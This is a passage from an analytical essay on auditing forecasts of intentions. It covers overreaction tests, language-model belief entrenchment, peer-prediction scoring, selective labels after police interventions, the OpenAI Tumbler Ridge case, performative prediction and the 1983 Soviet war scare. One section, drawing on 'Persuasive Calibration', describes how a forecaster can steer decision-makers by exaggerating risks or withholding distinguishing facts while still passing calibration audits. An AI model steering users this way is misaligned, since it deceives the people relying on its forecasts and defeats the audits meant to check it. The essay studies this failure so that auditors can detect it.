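Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts from the geopolitical tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Over nearly 300 events, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. Moore and colleagues had found largely the same volunteers to be overconfident by only about two points. People can therefore be close to calibrated on average and still revise their forecasts too much.

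Random noise also makes forecasts move. If a system's answers vary by about 5 percentage points when it is asked the same question repeatedly, each new answer adds 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the movement on average. Fifty daily updates would add 0.25, as much as going from 50% to certainty, even with no news. An auditor can fairly count this against the system if users see the varying numbers. If the noise comes from the auditor's own method of measuring the system's beliefs, the auditor has to correct for it.

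### Whether language models revise too much or too little

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's initial belief predicted how it would revise that belief while reasoning. A judge model read the reasoning and estimated the belief at each stage. In 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning, higher initial probabilities went with larger upward revisions, a pattern He and colleagues call entrenchment. On forecasting questions, the effect averaged 0.037 per reasoning step, so a model starting at 80% would move about 2 percentage points further upwards in one step than one starting at 20%. Setups with more predictable revisions also had worse Brier scores on these questions.

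By contrast, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that five frontier models overreacted to new data when they chose chemistry and biology experiments and learned from the results. Their beliefs moved most after the first batch of results. The paper also corrected an error in the earlier method. Noise in the judge's readings makes even a rational forecaster appear to overreact, because if the first reading of a belief happens to be too high, the next will probably be lower.

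That error can't easily explain He and colleagues' result, because independent noise would have hidden entrenchment rather than created it. The two findings more likely differ because He and colleagues' models made revisions mostly by reasoning about information they already had, while Akke and colleagues' models kept receiving new results. A system that forecasts intentions may do both, so an auditor should test it on the kinds of updates it will make in use.

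Averaging can also hide errors that offset each other. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A system with the same bias could pass a test that pooled weak evidence, such as routine troop movements, with strong evidence, such as leaked war plans. The movement test can also miss predictable revisions, as Augenblick and Rabin themselves point out. A forecaster that always goes from 50% to 75% is plainly irrational because its revisions are predictable, but it passes because its movement and its reduction in uncertainty are both 0.0625. Checking the average direction of its revisions would catch the error.

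### Scoring forecasters against each other

If there is no answer to score against, an auditor can score forecasters against each other. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses a simple version of this, comparing models' revisions with shifts in human crowd forecasts. Other methods are designed to reward honesty as well as agreement.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

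score for an answer = log(actual share / predicted share).

The predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions, and each person gets a separate score for the accuracy of their own prediction. Suppose 40% of a large group of analysts say that the state has decided to attack, but the group predicted that only 25% would say so. A "yes" answer then scores log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and a "no" answer scores log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, although most analysts said no.

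The method rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An analyst who believes that the state has decided will expect that view to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. This argument assumes many respondents who started with the same prior and would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. It also assumes that the others answer honestly. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method mainly by asking people what they recognised, and a later study found that it made answers to online surveys more honest. But making analysts more honest about their opinions doesn't necessarily make their judgments of a government's intentions more accurate.

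*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced peer prediction, which uses one person's answer to predict another's. Suppose half of the states in question have decided to attack, and two analysts each see a separate report that points the right way 80% of the time. If the first analyst says "yes", the scorer calculates a 68% chance that the second will too (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and if the first says "no", a 32% chance. The first analyst's penalty is the Brier score of that prediction, measured against the second analyst's answer. If the first analyst's report points to yes, the expected penalty is 0.22 for saying "yes" and 0.35 for saying "no". Honesty gives the lower expected penalty as long as the second analyst is honest and the scorer knows the prior and the reliability of the reports.

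However, if both analysts always say "yes" without reading anything, each gets a penalty of only 0.32², or about 0.10. They score better than honest analysts even though their answers carry no information.

Reciprocal scoring tries to prevent this by recruiting people with good forecasting records. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide these forecasters into independent teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. The best strategy is to work out the truth if everyone expects the other team to work hard and be unbiased, nobody colludes, and nobody has important information that the other team lacks.

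Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on questions whose answers could later be checked, such as oil prices and Covid cases at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One could win prizes for accuracy, another for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third only by lottery. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each person's forecast, the accuracy group did slightly better than the panel group. This is good evidence that rewarding people for predicting the panel's forecasts motivates them about as well as rewarding them for accuracy.

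Their second study shows its weakness. In August 2020, two teams of proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US Covid deaths. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2021, without any new policy, was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

The condition about private information is especially hard to meet for intentions. The best evidence of a state's plans may be one intercepted call. An analyst who has heard the call but expects that the other team hasn't will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams so that someone on the other team will probably find the same information, but this works better for an obscure article than for a secret. They also cite a theoretical result that, in similar games,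 forecasters report what they all know in common.

### Why shared errors defeat these methods

Suppose ten language models have learned from the same commentary that a certain kind of government usually bluffs. Each gives a 10% chance that such a government has decided to attack, when 40% of them actually have. Their forecasts match, so none gets a penalty under reciprocal scoring. A model that gave 40% would get a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 for differing from the others. Scored against what the governments had actually decided, each of the ten would have an average Brier score of 0.33, while the model that gave 40% would have 0.24.

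The models wouldn't have to agree exactly for this to happen. If each model is typically off by 20 points and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, their forecasts will typically lie only about 9 points from the group's average, but that average will be about 18 points from the truth. If the errors were independent, averaging ten models would cut the error to about 6 points. An auditor who sees only the forecasts can't tell whether the models agree because of good evidence or because of a shared mistake.

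Language models are likely to share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. The models that Blandfort and Pawar asked to predict their own behaviour seemed to rely on a common picture of AI assistants, which matched their actual behaviour poorly. An auditor can measure how strongly models' errors agree on questions with known answers, such as past votes, but the level of agreement may differ for secret decisions. Adding forecasters with other sources, such as regional experts, helps only to the extent that they don't share the models' assumptions. Rewards for honesty don't correct shared mistakes, because a model can honestly report a mistaken belief. Such rewards affect a model only if its training or its developer responds to the scores.

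### A coherent forecaster that is always wrong

Suppose half of the states being forecast have decided to attack. A forecaster starts with a 50% chance of attack for every state, reads the evidence, and becomes certain of the wrong answer. Its final forecast is 0% for the states that have decided to attack and 100% for the rest.

The forecaster's probabilities for each claim and its negation add up to 100% at every stage, so it can't be Dutch-booked. Its forecasts go up as often as down, so nobody can predict the direction from the starting point. Each forecast moves by 0.5, and the square of that movement, 0.25, equals the fall in uncertainty from 0.25 to zero, so the forecaster passes Augenblick and Rabin's test exactly. A second model with the same training makes the same mistakes, and each predicts the other perfectly. Yet the forecaster's final Brier score is 1, the worst possible, while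 a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

A forecaster that is certain of the wrong answers can produce the same pattern of numbers as a perfect forecaster, with the states swapped. An auditor cannot distinguish the two from the numbers alone, however many questions they ask, but a single verified answer would show that the first forecaster's certainty is misplaced. By contrast, probabilities for opposite claims should average 50%, so a system whose probabilities average 55% is miscalibrated whatever the states' intentions turn out to be.

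## Outcomes hidden by acting on the forecast

Suppose a system gives a 30% chance that a man will attack a school if nobody stops him. The police detain him, and no attack happens. We would expect that outcome whether he had been about to attack or had never meant any harm. By acting on the forecast, the police removed the evidence that could have tested it, even if he never learns of the forecast.

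Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Someone's decision determines which outcomes are observed, so the labelled cases aren't a random sample. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses the example of bail. A court wants to know whether a defendant would fail to appear if released, but it can observe this only for those whom judges release. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which is about diagnosing heart disease, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, which can arise when doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients.

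### Bounds that need no assumptions

Suppose the system gives 1,000 people a 30% risk each. The police intercept 600 of them, and 60 of the other 400 go on to act. Without intervention, the rate could have been anywhere from 6%, if none of the 600 would have acted, to 66%, if all of them would have. The 30% forecast is exactly right if 240 of the 600 would have acted, but auditors can't confirm or reject the forecast from these data. The Brier score could be anything from 0.11 to 0.35.

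The police presumably intercepted the people who worried them most. An auditor who ignored those people would find that 15% of the rest had acted, and would call the system badly overconfident without accounting for how the police chose whom to intercept.

The gap between the bounds equals the share of people intercepted, here 60 percentage points. A larger sample with the same proportions would give the same bounds. The bounds are useful only when interceptions are fairly rare. If the police had intercepted 200 people and 60 of the other 800 had acted, the true rate would be at most 26%, so a forecast of 30% would be too high.

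The problem is worst when the forecast triggers the intervention. If the police intercept everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%, an auditor can draw the calibration curve up to 50% but has no labels for the higher forecasts, which have the most serious consequences.

### What each assumption buys

If the police chose at random whom to intercept, the 400 people they left alone are a fair sample of the 1,000. The estimate is then 15%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and the system is clearly overconfident. Hardly any police force chooses at random, though.

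It is more plausible that the police relied on facts in their files. Suppose the files record whether each person had tried to buy a weapon:

| | People | Intercepted | Left alone | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to buy a weapon | 600 | 500 | 100 | 45 |
| Did not | 400 | 100 | 300 | 15 |

If the police used no other information, the people they left alone in each row are a fair sample of that row. Inverse probability weighting counts each of them as 1 divided by the chance of being left alone. That chance was one in six in the top row and three in four in the bottom row, so each person left alone counts as 6 in the top row and 4/3 in the bottom. The weighted number who would have acted is 45 × 6 + 15 × 4/3 = 290, or 29%. The system now looks well calibrated, although the totals are the same as before.

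The method fails if the police also used information that isn't in the files, such as a worried phone call from a suspect's mother. The people they left alone would then be less dangerous than those they intercepted, even within the same row. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range for such cases instead of a single figure. An auditor can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much the hidden information could matter. If the intercepted people in each row were between half and twice as likely to act as those left alone, the true rate is between 17.5% and 52%.

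Weighting also works only if some people of every kind were left alone. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because some cases look so clear that decision-makers always treat them the same way. If the police intercepted all 200 people who had named a target, no weight could make up for the missing labels, and those 200 alone would leave a range of 20 points.

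Comparing strict and lenient decision makers can help even when they use unrecorded information. Suppose the 1,000 cases are split at random between two police teams, 500 to each. The strict team intercepts 450 people, and 2 of the other 50 act. The lenient team intercepts 150, and 58 of the other 350 act. Anywhere from none to all of those 150 would have acted if left alone, so the lenient team's rate is between 58/500 and 208/500, or about 12% to 42%. Because the cases were assigned at random, these bounds apply to everyone.

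The comparison shows more if the strict team would intercept everyone the lenient team would, plus 300 others. The extra interceptions then prevented 58 − 2 = 56 acts, so about 19% of those 300 people would have acted. For the 30% forecast to be right overall, 92 of the 150 people whom both teams would intercept (61%) would have had to act. Investigators can compare this much more specific claim with what they know about those 150 people.

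| Assumption | Share who would have acted | Forecast of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% to 66% | Undecided |
| Interception at random | 15% | Too high |
| Interception based only on recorded facts | 29% | About right |
| Hidden information at most halves or doubles the rate | 17.5% to 52% | Undecided |
| Random assignment to a strict or a lenient team | 12% to 42% | Undecided |

All five rows fit the same totals of 600 interceptions and 60 acts, so the result depends on which assumption the auditor chooses. The auditor should base that choice on how the police made their decisions, not on how plausible the result looks.

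### A user OpenAI did not report

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account. After staff reviewed it, OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026).

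The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reported that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account and some had recommended telling the police, but leaders overruled them. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that lawsuits blame OpenAI's global affairs team for that decision and that the company denies the claim.

The attack is weak evidence about the reviewers' calibration. There is no public record of them giving a probability. If they correctly put the risk from accounts like this one at 1%, one in a hundred would still be followed by an attack. An auditor would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had decided not to report, but the public hears only about the ones whose owners attack somebody. Outsiders also can't easily judge how much risk the conversations indicated. British Columbia is suing OpenAI,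 and its attorney general says the company refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account today. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag an account, trained staff assess it in context, and the most worrying cases get a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others, even if the user hasn't discussed a target, means and timing. The looser criteria may save lives, but they will also hide the outcome in more cases.

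In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the police or other authorities, and it says these referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't say how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users or conversations they came from. Even if none of the people referred went on to attack anyone, that would be poor evidence for OpenAI's claim, because we would see the same result whether the police had stopped twenty attacks or nobody had been planning one.

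One of the two news reports that OpenAI cites in support is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in detention, so the referral probably came before the third quarter began. His arrest doesn't establish what he intended, since his lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

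OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't listed the metrics. A calibration audit would need the risk that reviewers assigned to each case before the referral, what the police did, and what they found. Even with those records, some evidence will be missing. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will soon be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, which will also cut off later messages that might have clarified the user's intentions.

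### Why most alarms are false

Serious violence is so rare that even a good system will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose 10 of a million users are planning an attack, and an automated filter flags 9 of them along with 1% of everyone else, about 10,000 people. Fewer than one in a thousand flagged users is planning an attack.

The filter could still be perfectly calibrated, but it would have to assign flagged users an average risk of about 0.09%. It also discriminates well, since a planner is 90 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else. For half of the users it flags to be planners, it would have to flag fewer than one harmless user in 100,000.

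Further review can help a great deal. Under the table's assumptions, reviewers dismiss 99% of the harmless users, investigators dismiss 95% of those who remain, and each stage wrongly dismisses one real planner.

| Stage | Planners remaining | Harmless users remaining | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Staff review | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Deeper investigation | 7 | 5 | 58% |

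These figures are invented, and the last row is probably optimistic. If a novelist's murder plot is realistic enough for the filter and the reviewers to flag it, it may well fool the investigators too. If the investigators dismissed only half of the 100 harmless users, just 12% of the people referred would be planners.

A high rate of false alarms can be reasonable. If a company considers missing an attacker 50 times as bad as reporting a harmless user, it should report anyone whose risk of attacking is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Nearly all the users it reports just above that line will be harmless, even if every probability is right. The disagreement inside OpenAI may have been about where to set this line. The Next Web reported that leaders applied a "higher threshold", so they and the employees who wanted to call the police could have agreed about the risk. How many harmless users a company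 should report to stop one attack is a value judgment that a calibration audit can't settle, because it only checks the probabilities.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

Randomised non-intervention is the most reliable remedy. The police would leave a randomly chosen share of the suspects alone and see what they did. If they left 5% alone, each of those people would represent 20 suspects in the estimate, and no hidden information could bias it.

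Randomly choosing not to act on some forecasts is unacceptable when they predict serious violence. Measuring a 30% risk to within 10 percentage points takes about 81 people, and if the forecast is right, about 24 of them will attack. The method is defensible for smaller harms. A bank could let through a random sample of small payments that look fraudulent and refund the customers who lose money. A lottery is also easier to justify when the police can't follow up every case, although they could then no longer prioritize the cases that worry them most. They could limit the lottery to borderline cases, but would then learn nothing about the calibration of the highest forecasts.

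In a silent trial, the system logs its forecasts, but nobody sees or acts on them until the outcomes are in. The police may still intercept some people for their own reasons, so some outcomes stay hidden, but usually fewer than when the police also act on the forecasts. This raises an ethical problem, because the log may contain a 90% risk of murder that nobody has passed on. Researchers could have the system alert someone when a forecast exceeds a set risk level, but they would then lose the labels for those forecasts. A company that ran such a trial might also face lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge if one of the people in the log killed someone.

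A retrospective test would avoid much of this difficulty. OpenAI could apply its current, looser referral criteria to accounts it reviewed under the old ones. Some of those accounts, like the one from June 2025, would be referred today but weren't at the time, so no referral affected what their owners did next. The share of these users who went on to attack somebody would be direct evidence of the risk in the cases that the new criteria add. The reviewers would need to be unaware of the outcomes, and any language model used in the test must not have been trained on reports of the attacks. Bans may also have changed what some of the users did. The main ethical concern is privacy, because the company would have to keep old conversations and match them with police records, mostly for people who never hurt anyone.

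Evidence found after an interception, such as weapons or written plans, can replace some of the missing labels without leaving anyone at risk. Suppose the police search the 600 people they intercepted and find such evidence for 240. If those 240 would all have acted and the other 360 wouldn't, the total, including people who weren't intercepted, is 300 in 1,000, as forecast. If one in five of the 240 would have backed out and 5% of the 360 would have acted anyway, the total is 270, or 27%. If the forecast was only that a person intended to attack, a written plan may be a better label than an attack, since people can abandon plans they meant to carry out.

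A search can wrongly implicate someone who owns weapons legally, and it can miss an attacker who wrote nothing down. The police can estimate how many attackers they miss by also searching the homes of the 60 people who did act. If they find weapons or plans in only 45 of those homes, they are probably missing about a quarter of the real attackers among the intercepted people too, and perhaps more if they intervened before those people had prepared. Officers who know that the system gave someone a 90% risk may search harder or read more into an ambiguous diary, so the searchers should follow a fixed procedure and not see the forecast.

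### Legal limits on predicting crimes

The EU's AI Act bans some of these forecasts however well calibrated they are. Article 5(1)(d), as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits AI systems that predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. It doesn't prohibit systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the reason is that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, not on predictions of it.

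The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, as Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reported. Amendments to the Act that came into force in July 2026 added new prohibitions, including one on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent, but left the crime-prediction ban in place.

The ban is narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum says it doesn't cover predictions about places, such as which streets will have burglaries, and that the Act exempts systems used only for national security. The Act therefore wouldn't normally cover an intelligence agency's forecasts of a foreign government's plans. The ban can apply to a private company that has public powers by law, acts on behalf of the police, or is legally required to predict whether people will commit crimes, as banks are when they screen customers for money laundering.

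A chatbot company that checks its users' messages for signs of a planned attack probably falls outside the ban, because it acts on its own initiative, assesses what people have written and has staff review the cases. A company that ranked users by personality for the police would be much more likely to break the law.

Crime-prediction systems that the ban doesn't cover may still count as high-risk, which would make them subject to requirements such as human oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments postponed the obligations for this category of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

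Existing rules can already stop a system that performs badly. The Future of Privacy Forum describes OxRec, an algorithm that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. An investigation found that it had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, and the justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it. Predictions of reoffending are easier to audit than predictions of attacks that are then foiled, because most offenders are eventually released and courts record their new convictions.

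CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, objects that proposals to restrict access to chatbots don't specify what companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour. After Tumbler Ridge, the government and OpenAI reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. If those experts recorded a probability for each case before learning what OpenAI had decided, an auditor could see whether they and OpenAI disagreed about the risk or only about when to call the police.

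## Forecasts that make themselves true or false

Suppose a government's forecasting system gives a 70% chance that a neighbouring state will attack this year, and the government publishes the figure. The neighbour's leaders may strike first because they conclude that the government is about to mobilise. Or they may call off a planned attack because they think they have lost the advantage of surprise. In both cases, publishing the forecast changes the probability of an attack, and researchers call such a forecast performative.

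Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the term to the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it makes the promise. Most of their examples are everyday ones. A bank that expects a customer to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. A navigation app can send so many drivers down the fastest route that it stops being the fastest. Schools give extra help to pupils who a model predicts will drop out, hoping to make the prediction false. A private forecast can also make itself true or false if the forecaster acts on it and the other side notices, as could happen between the language models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises.

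When the police intercept a suspect, an auditor can't see what the suspect would have done otherwise. If the system instead forecasts what will actually happen, including the effects of any intervention, the auditor can score every forecast against its outcome. But a good score may only mean that people reacted to the forecasts in ways that made the forecasts accurate.

### One calibrated forecast, two or none

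Let q(p) be the true probability of an attack after the government publishes a forecast of p. The forecast is calibrated only if p = q(p).

Suppose q(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, so that the chance of an attack rises from 20% after a forecast of 0% to 80% after a forecast of 100%. The only calibrated forecast is 50%. An auditor who found that attacks followed 74% of the system's 90% forecasts would normally recommend lowering those forecasts to 74%. But attacks would then follow only 64% of them. Repeating the correction lowers the forecast to 64%, then 59%, and eventually close to 50%, but each round requires a new set of outcomes.

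The Brier score does not help here because it is worst at the only calibrated forecast. Its expected value for a forecast of p is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the calibrated forecast of 50% and 0.20 at either 0% or 100%. Training the system to minimise the Brier score would therefore push its forecast to one of these extremes. Both extremes get the same score, even though one leads to fewer attacks.

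Suppose a rival strikes with probability 10% if the forecast is below 50%, and with probability 90% otherwise. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are then both calibrated. The table compares forecasters who each face 100 identical crises with this rival.

| Forecaster | Attacks | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 10% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Always says 90% | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
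| Tosses a coin to choose 10% or 90% | 50 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The forecaster that always announces 90% passes the audit, although its forecasts caused 80 attacks that a forecast of 10% would have avoided. The coin-tosser scores even better despite knowing nothing about the crises. Its AUROC is 0.90 and its discrimination is 64% of the outcome variance, because its own announcements created the differences it seems to have detected.

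A third kind of rival is more likely to attack when its victim seems unprepared. It attacks with probability 0.9 if the forecast is below 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise. No forecast can be calibrated, because a forecast below 0.5 makes an attack likely and any other forecast makes it unlikely. This can happen only because the rival's behaviour changes abruptly at 0.5. If the probability of attack q(p) changed continuously with the forecast p, then q(p) − p would be at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1, so it would equal zero for some forecast, and that forecast would be calibrated.

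Abrupt changes are common in practice because people often act when a forecast crosses a threshold. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who pay extra attention to pupils whose predicted chances fall below a fixed value.

### Passing the test whatever the reaction

According to Perdomo, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could defeat them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that calibrated public forecasts can exist, but they didn't show how to find them efficiently. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find them efficiently, even against the rival who attacks the unprepared, if it can choose its forecasts partly at random.

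Suppose the forecaster says 49% in half of the crises and 50% in the others. The rival attacks in 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, so attacks follow half of the forecasts, which average 49.5%. An auditor who rounds forecasts to the nearest ten points will find almost perfect calibration, but one who separates the 49% forecasts from the 50% forecasts will find errors of about 40 points in each group. Perdomo's tests give errors weights that vary smoothly with the forecast, so they treat 49% and 50% almost alike, and the forecaster can bring the two numbers as close together as it needs to.

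One algorithm that finds such forecasts records its past errors. For each forecast it might make, it adds up those errors, giving more weight to errors from similar cases with similar forecasts, and chooses the forecast at which the total is zero. If the total is never zero, it forecasts 0% or 100%. The algorithm needs no theory of the rival, and it works even if the rival sees each forecast before acting. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands anyone's intentions.

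The tests can also check calibration within groups of cases, such as crises between democracies. This stronger requirement is called multicalibration. The main difficulty is getting enough data. With 100 tests, Perdomo's formula requires about 177,000 forecasts with known outcomes to guarantee, with 95% certainty, an average error of at most 5 percentage points on each test. Fewer might be enough in practice. A chatbot company could collect 177,000, but a foreign ministry couldn't. The guarantee for the finished system also assumes that people keep reacting to forecasts in the same way, but a rival who learns from experience will change how they react.

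A forecaster can pass these tests and still be useless. In Perdomo's counterexample, the true probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster that always predicts almost exactly 50% passes every smooth test, but it explains none of the variation in outcomes and its Brier score is 0.25, the worst possible in this example. If it always predicted 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and its Brier score would be 0.01. But because those forecasts would be one point too low, they would fail a strict enough calibration audit that the 50% forecasts would pass.

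Kehrenberg and colleagues explain why an auditor might miss the better option. A forecaster is performatively stable if no alternative would have scored better on the outcomes that followed its own forecasts. It is performatively optimal if it scores better than any alternative would have scored on the outcomes caused by that alternative's forecasts. An auditor can check stability from one system's record, but checking optimality requires knowing what would have happened if the government had published other forecasts.

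### Harm and steering

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, credit van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) with the point that correct forecasts can be harmful. Suppose, for example, that 60% of patients with a certain cancer would survive with a gruelling treatment and 30% without it. A model arbitrarily gives half of these patients a 30% chance of survival and the other half 60%. Doctors don't treat the first group because treatment seems futile, and 30% of them survive. They treat the second group, and 60% survive. The model is perfectly calibrated and seems to distinguish between the groups, but its forecasts caused the deaths of 30 of every 100 untreated patients.

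The people who deploy a forecaster may want to influence its users' decisions, though the model in this example has no such motive. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) analyses a forecaster with this aim and a user who takes every forecast at face value, under a rule that limits the forecaster's expected calibration error. Suppose a minister mobilises the army whenever the forecast risk of attack is at least 70%, and an adviser wants the army mobilised. The adviser knows that the risk is 60% in 50 of 100 crises and 20% in the other 50. By saying 70% instead of 60%, the adviser gets 50 mobilisations instead of none, with an expected calibration error of just 0.05.

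Feng and Tang show that, when the forecaster's gain depends only on what the user is told, the best strategy is to exaggerate high probabilities, understate low ones and report middling ones accurately. They point out that neural networks often show the same pattern without any such incentive. An auditor therefore can't tell from the calibration curve whether a system is steering its users or is overconfident.

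An adviser can steer decisions even with no calibration error. Suppose the risk of attack is 90% in 30 crises and 40% in 20 others. An adviser who says 70% in all 50 is perfectly calibrated, because 27 + 8 = 35 attacks will follow, but the minister will mobilise 50 times instead of 30. The adviser has withheld what distinguishes the two groups. An auditor could catch this by checking calibration within each group, but would first have to find the fact that separates them, such as whether the neighbour had called up its reserves.

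### A forecasting programme that asked for alarm

In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services began watching for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, under a programme called RYAN, after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a review for the US president that remained secret until 2015, describes a computer model that the KGB had been running since 1979. The model used 40,000 weighted items of data, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees supplied it with new data.

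*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the model estimated Soviet power had fallen to 45% of American power by 1984. KGB analysts inferred intention from this estimate of strength by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. More data on budgets and currency reserves could have improved the estimate, but couldn't have tested the assumption.

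Officers abroad looked for more direct signs. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) covered politics, the armed forces, intelligence services and civil defence, among other areas. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer count 292 indicators in the full catalogue, some about activity in the White House parking lot. They also quote Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, calling the programme a "vicious circle". Moscow required officers to report alarming information even if they doubted it, then became alarmed by the reports and demanded more.

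In Bayesian terms, suppose Moscow starts with a 1% probability that an attack is coming, and believes that an alarming report is three times as likely if one is coming as if one isn't. Three independent reports would raise the probability to about 21%. But if officers have to send such reports whatever they see, the reports are equally likely whether or not an attack is coming, and the probability should stay at 1%. The forecast leads to the reports that seem to confirm it, so this loop doesn't require the Americans to know about the forecast or react to it.

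The greater danger was that the Americans would react. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, decided not to raise the alert level in response. If he had, KGB officers would have had real preparations to report. The political scientist Robert Jervis called this process a spiral, in which each side's precautions look hostile to the other. He contrasted it with deterrence, in which visible preparations make an aggressor back down. In a spiral q rises with p, and under deterrence it falls, so a forecaster needs to know which applies before it can predict the effect of publishing a warning.

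The Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have placed relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It also criticised two US intelligence estimates from 1984 that had "strongly" rejected the idea that Soviet leaders saw a real danger of imminent conflict. The Board wanted analysts to set out the main explanations of Soviet behaviour, give each a rough probability, and assess the risk to the United States of wrongly dismissing it. As in deciding whether to report a chatbot user to the police, even a small probability can justify acting if missing the danger would be bad enough.

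Historians still dispute how dangerous the episode was. Fischer (1997), in a study published by the CIA, judged that the Soviet fears were closer to genuine than to propaganda. CIA analysts judged in December 1983, in a report published by the National Security Archive, that Moscow was playing up the danger of war and didn't expect a confrontation soon. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer 83 and that the Warsaw Pact observed the exercise calmly. East German records partly support this. Schaefer and colleagues found that East Germany, the Soviet ally that contributed most to RYAN, didn't start collecting for it in earnest until 1985.

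Some of these claims are compatible. Soviet leaders could have feared an American attack in the coming years without mistaking this exercise for one, and the KGB could have been running a computer model in Moscow before its network for reporting signs of attack was ready. The evidence for a general fear is much better than the evidence that anyone came close to ordering a strike. The Board had access to secret intelligence from all sources, but it called its account a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence.

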